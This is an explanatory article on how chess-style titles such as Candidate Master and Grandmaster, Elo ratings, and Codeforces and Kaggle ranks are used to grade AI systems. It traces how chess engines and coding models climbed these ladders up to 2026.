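# Grading AI performance by levels, from candidate to grandmaster

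## What performance levels are and where the names come from

A performance level is a named grade for how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does a task or a set of tasks. The best-known grades of this kind come from chess, where strong players rise from Candidate Master to Grandmaster, and researchers, companies and journalists now use "Grandmaster" for machines as well. People more commonly describe AI systems as narrow or general, which indicates how many things a system does but not how well it does them.

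Stockfish and o3 show how people use the label. Stockfish is a free chess engine, a program that only picks chess moves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on language models that play chess, puts Stockfish's strongest setting at 3200 or more on the Elo scale, which rates players from their game results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between those players. Human players can qualify as Grandmasters starting at 2500. o3 is a language model from OpenAI that people use as a chatbot. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 was rated 2727 on Codeforces, a website where programmers race to solve problems. A person becomes a Grandmaster there at 2400.

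Both systems are therefore "grandmaster level", but their ratings don't show that Stockfish is the better of the two. A rating places a player among the opponents in one pool, and *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess engine that learned by trial, error and reward, warns that ratings from different pools cannot be compared. The label also doesn't show what else a system can do. The chatbot can add up a restaurant bill and translate a letter, while Stockfish can do neither. But the chatbot's Codeforces rating is evidence of how well it solves short, self-contained contest problems, which is different work from looking after a large program for a year.

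The label is imprecise even in chess. Engines mostly play other engines, and *Giraffe* points out that they have played too few games against people with official ratings to link the two rating pools accurately. The Stockfish figures come from tournaments the engine played against itself, and they change with the hardware, the version and the time allowed per move. Stockfish at full strength clearly beats every human player, but the size of its rating lead is an estimate.

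### Scores, thresholds and levels

A score is what a test produces, such as a rating or a percentage of correct answers. A threshold is the score at which a level begins, and a level is the named range of scores from one threshold up to the next. In chess, 2204 is a score, 2200 is a threshold, and Candidate Master is the level that starts there.

The figure of 2204 is Stockfish's approximate rating at skill setting 5. The engine has 21 settings, numbered 0 to 20, so that ordinary people can play against it. *Mixture of Masters* gives ratings of about 1320 for setting 0 and 1468 for setting 1, a difference of 148 points. The average step is 184 points from setting 1 to setting 5, and roughly 66 from there to setting 20. The setting numbers rank the versions correctly but don't show how far apart they are. Any set of levels has this problem unless its designers spaced the thresholds deliberately.

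Stockfish searches as deeply at setting 0 as at setting 20, but at the low settings it more often picks one of the worse moves on its list at random. A human Candidate Master and Stockfish at setting 5 have about the same rating, because ratings depend only on results, but they lose their games differently. The person fails to find the good move, while the engine finds it but plays another.

No authority has decided what rating makes someone a chess "beginner", so the number varies between sources. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, starts beginners at around 800, while *Giraffe* gives about 1000 for a beginner who knows the rules. "Club player" and "super-grandmaster" are informal in the same way. A chess federation has set the rating at which "grandmaster" begins, which is probably a good part of the name's appeal to people who want to describe a machine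 briefly.

### Narrow AI, general AI and generality

A narrow AI system, such as Stockfish, is built for one task or a small family of tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, quotes Nick Bostrom's observation that machines and animals already outdo people in narrow domains, such as bats at interpreting sonar, calculators at arithmetic, and chess programs at chess. *Learning to Play* calls this "special intelligence" and says that winning at one game cannot show the kind of intelligence that a test with unrestricted questions would probe.

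Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, regardless of how well it does each one. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, treat generality as breadth and performance as depth, and measure them separately. The chess engine Stockfish has a great deal of depth and almost no breadth. A chatbot that gives passable answers on a thousand subjects and excellent ones on none has breadth but little depth.

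Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ, and much of the disagreement is about how well the system must perform. Morris and colleagues describe AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Hoover Institution essay on national security, sets a much higher bar, requiring AGI to reach or begin to exceed the upper limits of human ability in all or most cognitive domains. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a similar bar for what it terms "full" AGI, which must match top human experts on essentially every cognitive task, and adds that no human being would meet this standard.

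A system as good as an ordinary adult at most things would be AGI under the definition Morris and colleagues use, but would fall well short of the other two. This is one reason informed people can disagree about the same model. Third Way's *What is the artificial intelligence singularity*, a memo from a Washington think tank, reports that the economist Tyler Cowen already counts o3, the model with the Codeforces rating, as AGI. Someone who uses the Hoover definition could accept every test result Cowen relies on and still disagree. The word "general" leaves the required level of performance unstated, and naming the level would at least make that choice explicit.

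### The four chess titles

The International Chess Federation, known by its French initials as FIDE, awards four titles open to all players. In ascending order, they are Candidate Master, FIDE Master, International Master and Grandmaster. A parallel set for women has rating requirements 200 points lower. The table gives the requirements under the rules that took effect on 1 January 2024 (FIDE, 2023).

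| Title | Rating to reach | Results to show | Lowest rating if won directly at a championship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate Master | 2200 | At least 30 rated games | 2000 |
| FIDE Master | 2300 | At least 30 rated games | 2100 |
| International Master | 2400 | Norms over at least 27 games, each at a performance of 2450 or better | 2200 |
| Grandmaster | 2500 | Norms over at least 27 games, each at a performance of 2600 or better | 2300 |

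The lower two titles depend almost entirely on reaching a set rating. The player must also have played enough games for the rating to be reliable, and the national federation must apply for the title. The upper two titles also require norms. A norm is a tournament result, normally over nine or more games, that meets the title's standard against strong enough opposition. Three nine-game norms make up the required 27 games.

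For a Grandmaster norm, the opponents must have an average rating of at least 2380. Against a field that averages exactly 2380, the player needs seven points from nine games. At least a third of the opponents, and no fewer than three, must be Grandmasters, and at least half must hold a title other than Candidate Master. Opponents must normally come from at least two federations other than the player's own. These conditions prevent players from earning the title by beating many weak opponents or the same few people repeatedly.

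Players can also earn a title directly through certain championship results, in which case they need only the lower rating in the table's last column. For example, under FIDE's *Table for Direct Titles effective from 1 January 2026*, a player who reaches the last eight of the Women's World Cup earns the Woman Grandmaster title. A player can therefore become a Grandmaster without ever having had a rating of 2500.

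A player can also remain a grandmaster long after they stop playing at that strength. They need to have reached a 2500 rating only "at some time", even briefly in the middle of a tournament, and the title then lasts for life unless FIDE withdraws it for cheating or misconduct. Someone who calls a program "grandmaster level" usually means instead that it would score like a player rated 2500 if it played today. That covers the rating but leaves out the norms. The program has no title either, since FIDE gives titles to players, through their federations.

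FIDE tries to keep the test for its titles the same from year to year. Its 2024 rules require that each player have at least two hours for a 60-move game. FIDE has since been piloting faster games at approved events, but no more than one norm from these events can count towards any title. The concern is that Grandmasters who qualified at different speeds might not be equally strong. This problem is worse when grading AI systems, because their results can change with computing power as well as time.

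Chess writers used "grandmaster" loosely in the nineteenth century as praise for the leading players. FIDE made it an official title in 1950, with a first list of 27 names that included Vasily Smyslov and Samuel Reshevsky. According to Wikipedia's article *FIDE titles*, the federation's congress voted on who deserved the title, and norms came only in 1957. FIDE added the titles of FIDE Master in 1978 and Candidate Master in 2002. The Soviet sports system had a rank of "candidate for master of sport", in chess among other sports, long before FIDE adopted the similar title.

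### Codeforces and Kaggle

Codeforces, a competitive programming site started by a team at Saratov State University in Russia, borrowed chess's ladder of titles most fully. Contestants gain or lose rating points after each contest based on how they place, much as chess players do after each game, and their rating alone determines their rank.

| Codeforces rank | Rating from |
|---|---|
| Newbie | below 1200 |
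| Pupil | 1200 |
| Specialist | 1400 |
| Expert | 1600 |
| Candidate Master | 1900 |
| Master | 2100 |
| International Master | 2300 |
| Grandmaster | 2400 |
| International Grandmaster | 2600 |
| Legendary Grandmaster | 3000 |

Codeforces uses three of the four chess title names, but each starts at a different rating than in chess. Candidate Master begins 300 points lower, and Grandmaster 100 points lower. Codeforces also has two ranks above Grandmaster that chess lacks, and o3's rating of 2727 falls in the lower one. A Codeforces contestant whose rating drops below 2400 loses the Grandmaster rank until the rating recovers, so the rank reflects current form, unlike the chess title.

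Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictions from a set of data, took title names from chess but not the rating system. Under the system it launched in 2016, the tiers were Novice, Contributor, Expert, Master and Grandmaster, and competitors climbed by winning medals. An Expert needed two bronze medals, a Master needed one gold and two silvers, and a Grandmaster needed five golds, including one won alone. In a large competition, roughly the top dozen teams won gold. Medals do not expire, so a Kaggle tier is permanent, like a chess title. But the system also rewards persistence, because a competitor who enters fifty contests has more chances to win five golds than an equally good one who enters six.

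The three Grandmaster titles are quite different achievements, so a company that reports "grandmaster level" without naming the field and the date leaves out most of what a reader needs to understand the claim.

### The names applied to machine intelligence

Level names such as candidate and grandmaster come from chess, and people apply them to AI by analogy. No government, laboratory or standards body appears to have published a general AI scale that runs from candidate to grandmaster. Policy writers tend to use other scales. The Third Way memo, for example, uses a five-level framework from Google DeepMind that grades performance and generality and has no chess titles.

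The closest thing to a formal proposal is *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which uses the grandmaster title but none of the lower ones. Its test runs a program through 1000 artificial "worlds", gives it a score called "local IQ", and counts it as an AI if the score is above 0.7. The paper explains the idea with a similar test for chess. One could define a chess program as anything that plays at a grandmaster's rating of 2500, but that rating depends on games against people, who are not a fixed standard. The paper instead proposes choosing 1000 chess programs, having the program being tested play each of them once, and declaring it a grandmaster if it scores more than 90%.

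This makes the test repeatable, but the difficulty is now in choosing the 1000 opponents. By FIDE's conversion table, a 90% score puts a player 366 points above the average of the opposition. If the 1000 programs averaged 1000 points, a "grandmaster" would be playing at about 1366, which is amateur chess. For the name to keep its usual meaning, the programs would have to average about 2134. The choice of 0.7 and of the 1000 worlds raises the same problem, but there is no established scale like Elo to check those choices against.

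### Three ways to fix a level

One way to assign a level is by results against opponents, as FIDE and Codeforces do. This requires a contest with winners and losers and a pool of opponents whose strength is already known. Chess has both, but writing a legal brief doesn't have either, at least not in a form that yields a rating.

A level can also be defined by a percentile, the share of a chosen comparison group that the system outperforms. *Giraffe* lets us roughly convert chess ratings to percentiles. In 2015, a rating of 2500 put a player in the top 0.68% of tournament players with an official rating, 2400 in the top 2.2%, and 2300 in the top 5.3%. A level defined as "better than 99% of rated players" would therefore have included everyone rated 2500 or higher and some players rated slightly lower. Far weaker players would be better than 99% of all the people who know how the pieces move,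 since most of those people never enter a tournament.

The remaining method is to describe what a system at each level can do and have judges decide which description fits. According to news reports, OpenAI's internal scale has five such levels, from systems that can hold a conversation to systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. Such a scale needs no opponents or reference population, so it can cover abilities that no contest measures. But the level a system receives depends almost entirely on how the judges interpret the descriptions, for example what they count as doing an organisation's work.

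## How chess ratings and titles are calculated

Chess titles depend on Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how the players will share the points. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, designed the system, which the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and FIDE about ten years later. A win earns one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. The usual formula is:

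E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400))

E is player A's expected score against player B, the average number of points per game that A should take. Ra is A's rating and Rb is B's. The number 400 sets the size of a rating point. If it were 800, the same expected score would require twice the rating gap.

Suppose a Grandmaster rated 2500 plays a Candidate Master rated 2200. Rb − Ra is −300, and dividing by 400 gives −0.75. Ten to the power of −0.75 is about 0.178, so E is 1 divided by 1.178, or 0.85. Over 100 games the Grandmaster should score about 85 points and the Candidate Master about 15, odds of roughly 5.6 to 1. These odds are for points and don't determine how many games will be drawn, since 85 wins and 15 losses give the same score as 70 wins and 30 draws.

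| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score, by the formula | Odds | The same score in FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.78 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.16 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 300 | 0.85 | 5.62 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 | 1.00 |

Every extra 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78, wherever on the scale the two players are.

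The last column comes from the rating regulations that FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024, which contain a lookup table instead of a formula. Elo derived his original table from the bell curve, and US Chess later switched to the formula above, a logistic curve. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that any such curve must give equal players 0.5 each, make the two opponents' scores add up to 1, and flatten out as it approaches 1. Both curves do this, and they differ noticeably only at large rating gaps, where FIDE counts a lead of more than 735 points as a certain win. Regan also notes that players with a 200-point lead score a little under 75% in practice, because ratings are uncertain.

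### How results change a rating

FIDE updates a rating by comparing what the player scored with what the table predicted:

R′ = R + K × (S − E)

R is the old rating and R′ the new one. S is the player's score, and E is now the expected score added up over the same games. A player gains or loses K rating points for each point scored above or below expectation. FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers until they have completed 30 games, and for juniors rated below 2300. K is 20 for other players who have never reached 2400, and permanently 10 for anyone who has. FIDE publishes a new rating list on the first day of each month.

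The Grandmaster in the example has a K of 10, so they gain 10 × (1 − 0.85), or 1.5 points, for beating the Candidate Master. They lose 3.5 points for a draw and 8.5 for a loss. The Candidate Master, with a K of 20, loses 3 points for a loss but gains 7 for a draw and 17 for a win. One player's gain need not equal the other's loss, so the total number of points in the system can drift.

The rule corrects a wrong rating, but slowly when K is 10. If the Grandmaster has improved to a true strength of 2600 and plays opponents rated 2500, she will average 0.64 per game where the table predicts 0.50, and gain about 1.4 points per game. At that rate she would need more than 70 games to gain the missing 100 points, and she will actually need more because the gains shrink as her rating rises. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, remarks that a professional would consider 50 games in a year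 a lot.

FIDE used to count any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400, so even the strongest player had an expected score of at most 0.92 per game and gained 0.8 rating points for beating a much weaker one. In October 2025 FIDE removed this limit for players rated 2650 or higher, about 70 people. Chess.com's *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura then scored 5.5 out of 6 at a Canadian tournament and lost 3.4 rating points. That loss implies an expected score of 5.84. Under the old limit, he would have lost only 0.2 points if all six opponents were rated more than 400 points below him.

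FIDE also uses its table in reverse, to convert a score into a rating difference. Adding that difference to the opponents' average rating gives a performance rating, which FIDE uses to award title norms. A Grandmaster norm requires a performance rating of 2600, so a player needs seven points from nine games against opponents averaging 2380, because the table converts a 78% score to a difference of 220 points.

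Newcomers get their starting rating in much the same way, except that FIDE adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. Someone who scores three points from five games against opponents averaging 1700 is treated as having scored four from seven against an average of 1729. Under the table, that score adds 50 points to the average, so the newcomer starts at 1779. The starting rating therefore depends on the opponents' ratings, which were calculated from the ratings of their own opponents.

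### What the numbers mean

Equal rating gaps predict equal scores, but the scale has little meaning beyond that. The FIDE regulations call it "an arbitrary one". If FIDE added 1000 points to every rating, the gaps and predictions would stay the same. No rating stands for zero skill, so ratings cannot show that one player is twice as good as another. A player rated 2400 is not twice as good as one rated 1200, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Adding 1000 points to both ratings would lower the ratio from 2 to about 1.5 without changing either player's skill.

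In 2024, FIDE gave all players rated between 1000 and 2000 a one-time increase and made 1400 the lowest rating on its list (*New rating regulations come into force*, 2024). Lower-rated players had been scoring better than their ratings predicted, and FIDE's statistician Jeff Sonas proposed raising each player's rating by 40% of its distance to 2000. A rating of 1000 became 1400, 1500 became 1700, and 1900 became 1940. Two players who had been 100 points apart were now 60 apart, so the stronger player's expected score against the weaker fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

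The 1400 floor isn't a natural zero either. In *CSE702 Week 2+*, notes for a seminar he teaches at the University at Buffalo, Regan finds rated players whose moves are worse than a 1400 rating implies, and he recommends lowering the floor to 1200 or below.

A title cuts this continuous scale at a chosen point. Players rated 2499 and 2500 are on opposite sides of the Grandmaster threshold, yet the formula predicts a score of about 501 to 499 over 1000 games between them. Magnus Carlsen, at his record rating of 2882, is on the same side as a player rated 2500, but the formula predicts that he would score 90% against that player. The title therefore separates players who are practically equal and groups together players who are far apart. Any threshold on a continuous scale does this, and the only remedy is to publish the score along with the level.

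FIDE chose to set the rating thresholds for its four titles 100 points apart, so a player exactly at one threshold should score 64% against a player exactly at the one below. US Chess chose to make its skill classes 200 points wide, which corresponds to an expected score of 76%.

### Elo and exponentiated Elo

The scale is partly a convention, so the apparent speed of progress along it is too. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, ran into this in 2018 after publishing a graph of the best chess programs' Elo ratings. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line over several decades, by about 50 points a year, while computers became exponentially faster. Felten concluded that exponential growth in what goes into an AI system can produce much slower growth in what comes out. Some readers objected that a steady gain in Elo is really exponential improvement.

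In his reply, *Singularity Skepticism 3*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten describes a second rating that he calls ExpElo. It can be written as X = 10^(R/400), where R is the Elo rating, so an Elo rating of 2200 becomes about 316,000 and 2500 becomes about 1,778,000. A player's expected score is their ExpElo divided by the sum of both players' ExpElos. For the 2500 player, that is 1,778,000 out of 2,094,000, or 0.85 again. The expected score depends on the difference between the players' Elo ratings or, equivalently, on the ratio of their ExpElos.

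From 2200 to 2500, the Elo rating rises by 14%, while the ExpElo rating grows 5.6-fold. The programs' gain of 50 Elo points a year is equivalent to ExpElo growth of 33% a year, or a doubling roughly every two years and five months. Felten points out that exponentiating any measure that grows linearly makes it grow exponentially, and taking the logarithm of any measure that grows exponentially makes it grow linearly. People can therefore use the same games to show that AI is advancing quickly or slowly.

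Felten's answer is to use the most natural measure for the task. For chess he chooses Elo, since chess officials adopted it long before debates about AI, and US Chess spaced its classes evenly along it. This is a sensible argument against picking a scale to suit a conclusion, but it doesn't show that skill itself grows in a straight line. US Chess adopted Elo's system to replace ratings that many observers considered inaccurate, and ExpElo would have predicted results just as accurately. Sami Liedes, commenting on the post, objected that we only have a ranking of players, so any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but answered that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a system labels wrongly.

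Liedes slightly overstates the point, since game results also show by how much one player outscores another. But error rates are less natural than Felten suggests. Going from 4% wrong to 2% wrong halves a system's errors but raises its share of right answers only from 96% to 98%.

Claims about the speed of progress therefore need to hold on both the Elo and ExpElo scales. A program's expected score of 85% against its predecessor is the same on both, and so is the date on which it passed 2500 Elo. A slowdown also appears on both if ExpElo growth is measured as a percentage. For example, if the gain drops from 50 Elo points a year to 25, annual ExpElo growth drops from 33% to 15%. Whether performance is growing exponentially depends on the scale, so anyone who claims that it is needs to name the measure and give a reason for using it.

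Felten adds that both measures must eventually level off, because nobody can play better than perfectly. A player who errs on 1% of moves makes one error every two games if a game lasts fifty moves, so at worst the player loses half the games against a perfect opponent and draws the rest. That is a score of 25%, which puts the player no more than 200 points below perfection. Felten cited an estimate by Regan that perfect play would be rated about 3600, and expected the programs, then at 3400 to 3500, to level off within a few years. Yet the developers of Stockfish note that version 15.1 is rated above 4000 on some lists. Those ratings can exceed the estimate for perfect play because the lists use different scales, even though all of them use the word Elo.

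### Rating pools

Ratings are comparable only among players who have played each other or are linked by a chain of shared opponents. Two clubs that never play each other could both have an average rating of 1500 even if every member of one could beat every member of the other, and no one could tell from either club's results. Putting two groups on the same scale requires games between them, or at least one player with a known rating in both.

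Players can't directly compare their ratings on different chess websites. *Chess rating systems*, a help page on the free chess site Lichess, explains that FIDE uses Elo, while Chess.com and Lichess use two versions of a later system called Glicko. Lichess starts newcomers at 1500, and its median player stays near that figure. The page adds that ratings wouldn't be comparable even if every site used the same formula, because the players differ.

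Chess engines have their own rating pools. Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a group of hobbyists who test engines against each other, keeps separate lists for longer games, blitz and chess variants. According to *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), the testers adjust the thinking time to match one reference processor, so that an engine doesn't gain points by running on a faster computer.

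The testers' choice of starting positions affects the rating gap between engines. The best engines nearly always draw with each other from balanced positions. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which they call a convincing win. The winner scored 58.5%, which the rating formula converts to a lead of only 60 points. If the games start from positions that already favour one side, there are fewer draws and the gap between the same two engines is larger.

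People and engines now seldom play rated games against each other. Regan counted all the notable matches between them under tournament conditions over some forty years and found that they had played only in the low hundreds of games, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. More games would hardly help today, because with a gap of 800 points the weaker side should score only about one point in 100 games. No leading player will play enough games to measure that gap. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to rate the engine on a human scale.

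A rating point may not represent the same difference in strength in human and engine pools. Larry Kaufman, an engine developer, argues in the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* that tests between engines overstate the gaps that would appear on the human scale. Computer Chess Index (2026), a hobby project that runs engines as players on Lichess, found that 100 points on its engine list equal roughly 55 on Lichess. Both suggest that engine lists exaggerate gaps, but neither is strong evidence.

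Chess ratings for newer AI systems are often based on the ratings of engines. *Mixture of Masters* rated its language model on 600 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, and the researchers took Stockfish's ratings as given. Those ratings come from games between engines. When Stockfish's developers added a setting in 2019 that lets users choose an opponent's rating, they anchored the numbers to an older engine rated about 2000 on a CCRL list. The developer VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, described that anchor as a bit weak. A language model rated 1500 this way has been rated on its results against machines, which may not predict how it would do against a human club player rated 1500.

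### Rating players by their moves

Players who never meet can still be compared by the quality of their moves instead of their results. Regan and Haworth (2011) set out to do this, using strong chess programs to evaluate the moves. Moves also provide more data than results, since a professional who plays 50 games in a year makes around 2000 decisions.

A program gives every legal move in each position a value in hundredths of a pawn. The researcher then compares the move played with the program's highest-valued move. The simplest measures are the share of moves on which the two match and the average difference in value between them. Regan trained his full model on thousands of games by players of known rating. It converts a set of moves into an Intrinsic Performance Rating, the Elo rating of people who typically play that well.

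Average error is closely linked to ordinary ratings. Regan's seminar notes fit a straight line to games from the 2024 Chess Olympiad in Budapest, using average error adjusted for how lopsided the position was. On that line, the error is 0.3549 minus 0.0001114 times the rating, so a 2200 player gives away about 0.11 of a pawn per move and a 2500 player about 0.08.

Researchers can use this to check the rating system. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding distributions of chess performances*, found that the quality of play at a given rating had stayed nearly constant since the 1970s. By contrast, Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, treats rating inflation over that period as widely recognised.

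The method's accuracy is limited by the chess program that evaluates the moves. The Budapest line reaches zero error at a rating of about 3190, which would make that the rating of perfect play, but Regan's line for agreement with the program's preferred move doesn't reach 100% until above 5000. In the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan puts perfect play between 3500 and 4000 and attributes the problem to his program, which plays at about 3100 to 3200 at the speed he runs it. Ratings above 3100 are mostly noise. Even the leading engines choose different best moves in roughly a quarter of positions, so any of them would mark down a perfect player.

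Ismail analysed more than 1.5 billion moves and used an engine to calculate how many points each player lost per game. Carlsen lost 0.41 per game in world championship matches. The best version of Stockfish lost −0.29, which is better than the perfect score of zero, because it was stronger than the engine judging it. Ismail shows that a player stronger than the judge could also deliberately raise its score by playing inferior moves. Rating by results requires opponents near a system's own strength and rating by moves requires a stronger judge, and the best engines now lack both.

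Below that level, the method has other weaknesses. The simple measures ignore how hard the positions were. Correcting for that requires a predictive model such as Regan's, and Regan notes that even his rating reflects a player's accuracy more than the trouble the player causes the opponent. Ismail's own score, which also counts results, puts Bobby Fischer level with Carlsen in elite play. Fischer's moves were less accurate, and he apparently scored as high because his opponents made more mistakes. Small samples also make ratings imprecise. For the 1997 match between the machine Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, Regan rated Deep Blue at 2850 and Kasparov at 2585, with margins of error of 190 and 260 points. The ranges overlap, even though Deep Blue won the match.

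### A person's title and a program's grade

FIDE's update rule suits people, whose strength changes, because it gives recent games the most weight. Titles, however, are kept for life, even if the rating later falls. A given version of a chess program doesn't improve with practice or decline with age, so all its games are equally good evidence, and the margin of error shrinks as testers add more. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (15th August)* rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3797 in one chess variant, give or take 17 points, after 890 games. On another list, the engine Integral 7.0 has a margin of 3 points after 4198 games.

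That grade can be as permanent as a title, but it applies only to version 17.1, in that variant, at that speed and on that hardware. The next version must be graded separately. Stockfish's developers typically test each proposed change over tens of thousands of games, because a change that looks like an improvement may not be one. A company can keep calling a product "grandmaster level" after replacing the program inside it with an untested one.

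## How AI systems have moved up the ladders

Chess programs took four or five decades to get from beginner level to the top of the human range. On Codeforces, AI systems went from the middle of the field to first place in live contests in about four years. The start and end dates for chess are uncertain, and the coding titles depend heavily on how researchers ran the tests, but neither problem is big enough to explain the difference.

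### Chess from 1957 to 2020

Alex Bernstein and colleagues wrote the first complete chess program in about 1957. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, lists the milestones that followed. Programs began to beat club players in the 1960s. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 with a score of 4.5 to 1.5, but he lost one game, the first that any master had lost to a computer.

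In 1981 Robert Hyatt's Cray Blitz became the first chess program with a Master rating, which in the United States starts at 2200. Seven years later two programs from Carnegie Mellon University beat grandmasters. HiTech won a match against Arnold Denker, who was 74, and Deep Thought won a tournament game against Bent Larsen, a former candidate for the world championship. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. Programs took 16 years to get from a Master rating to beating the world champion, and nine of those years came after the first wins over grandmasters, a title that covers both Denker at 74 and Kasparov at his peak.

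AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from a beginner's rating to a higher rating than any person's. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, took the starting point from a diagram in Hans Moravec's 1999 book *Robot*, which puts a machine at about 800 in 1957. It took the end point from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which rated the engine Rybka 1.2 at 2902 in 2006, when the human record was Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts didn't use Deep Blue's 1997 match win over Kasparov as the end point because winning one match does not give a player the higher rating. By the rating formula, the score of 3.5 to 2.5 implies a lead of only 58 points, and six games are far too few to establish even that.

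The early data are poor. Moravec gives no source for the 800 rating. A 2002 article by L. Stephen Coles includes an unsourced graph that shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, several years before a complete chess program existed. Starting there would make the climb 56 years long. AI Impacts chose Moravec because he seemed more reliable and because the later start gives a shorter, more cautious estimate. The end date is also uncertain because the Swedish list and FIDE's rate separate pools of players. Katja Grace, the estimate's main author, had earlier used Kasparov's defeat as the end point in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015), which put the climb at about four decades, compared with two for backgammon. The climb therefore took somewhere between 40 and 56 years.

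By AI Impacts' dates, the best chess program gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006. The top rating on the Swedish list then rose to 3558 by July 2020, or about 47 points a year. So the programs' improvement did not slow when they passed the best human players.

In 2015, Grace argued that if narrow AI usually crosses the human range slowly, general AI should also take a while to get from the level of a minimally competent worker to that of a researcher. She also listed reasons why it might not. Faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess, where each doubling of computing power added only 30 to 60 points, while better algorithms or more training data might drive progress in general AI. Competitive programming has since provided a test, and AI crossed the human range there in far less time.

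### Codeforces ratings for language models

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode reached a Codeforces rating of about 1300, which makes it a Pupil, the second-lowest rank. It generated up to a million candidate programs for each problem and submitted ten. GPT-4, a general chatbot model released the next year, did worse. It outperformed fewer than 5% of human competitors in virtual contests, according to *Explaining Competitive-Level Programming Solutions using LLMs* (2023).

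These ratings are all estimates. Codeforces has banned AI tools from its rated contests since September 2024, although it cannot check whether contestants comply (*When the Scaffold Stays On*, 2026, describes the rule). Researchers therefore replay past contests and estimate the rating the system would have earned. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains one way to do this.

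OpenAI estimated o3's Codeforces rating from 12 contests held between December 2023 and August 2024, after the model's training data ended. All were open to Division 1, the highest-rated group of contestants. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs and a learned scoring function picked ten. OpenAI counted the problem as solved if any of the ten passed every test. Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, so OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. It then placed o3's total in each contest's final standings and chose the rating that made those finishing positions most likely, given the other contestants' ratings.

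| System | Estimated rating | Codeforces rank at that rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | Newbie |
| o1-preview | 1258 | Pupil |
| o1 | 1673 | Expert |
| o1-ioi, without special selection | 1807 | Expert |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | Candidate Master |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection strategy | 2214 | Master |
| o3 | 2724 | International Grandmaster |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and announced o3 that December, so the 1,916-point gain in the table took seven months. At the rate chess programs improved, the same gain would have taken about 45 years. The comparison is loose, because a Codeforces rating predicts who will place higher in a contest, while a chess rating predicts who will win a game.

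The three rows for o1-ioi describe the same trained model. OpenAI changed only how it chose which programs to submit, which gained the model 407 points and two ranks. o3 also benefited from selection. On one problem, only 6 of its 1,162 programs were correct, but o3 solved it on the first submission because the scoring function ranked one of the six first.

### The contests of 2026

In February 2026 Google announced that Gemini 3 Deep Think had a Codeforces rating of 3455, well above the 3000 needed for Legendary Grandmaster. That rating would have ranked it eighth in the world, but Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *GrandCode* that it was measured on old problems. Their own system, GrandCode, entered three live Codeforces rounds in March 2026 and finished first in each. Two of the rounds were Division 2, which is meant for lower-rated contestants, so these wins are weaker evidence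 than they sound. Only the round on 28 March was designed to include the strongest contestants. GrandCode scored 15,008 points in that round from a single account, even though the team delayed its submissions until the human contestants had nearly finished.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 were a harder test. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites 12 of the world's best programmers to its finals each year, and this time it let an OpenAI system compete alongside them in an exhibition that OpenAI sponsored. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system had no internet access and solved all five problems in the algorithm division, scoring 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, and there were two problems that no human solved. The system also won the heuristic division, in which contestants look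 for the best approximate answer to an open-ended problem. A year earlier, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had beaten OpenAI's entry in that division.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, took place a month later. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe running an Nvidia model on the problems during the contest, before anyone had published them. The model scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold-medal cutoff was 361.12, and the best student scored 498.27.

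o1-ioi earned its Master rating with a system that OpenAI had built for the IOI of September 2024. Counting from then, AI went from master to first place in about 18 months if GrandCode's wins are enough, or 22 months if only the AtCoder finals count. Chess programs needed 16 years for the same stretch. The two Master titles aren't equivalent, but no plausible adjustment would turn two years into 16.

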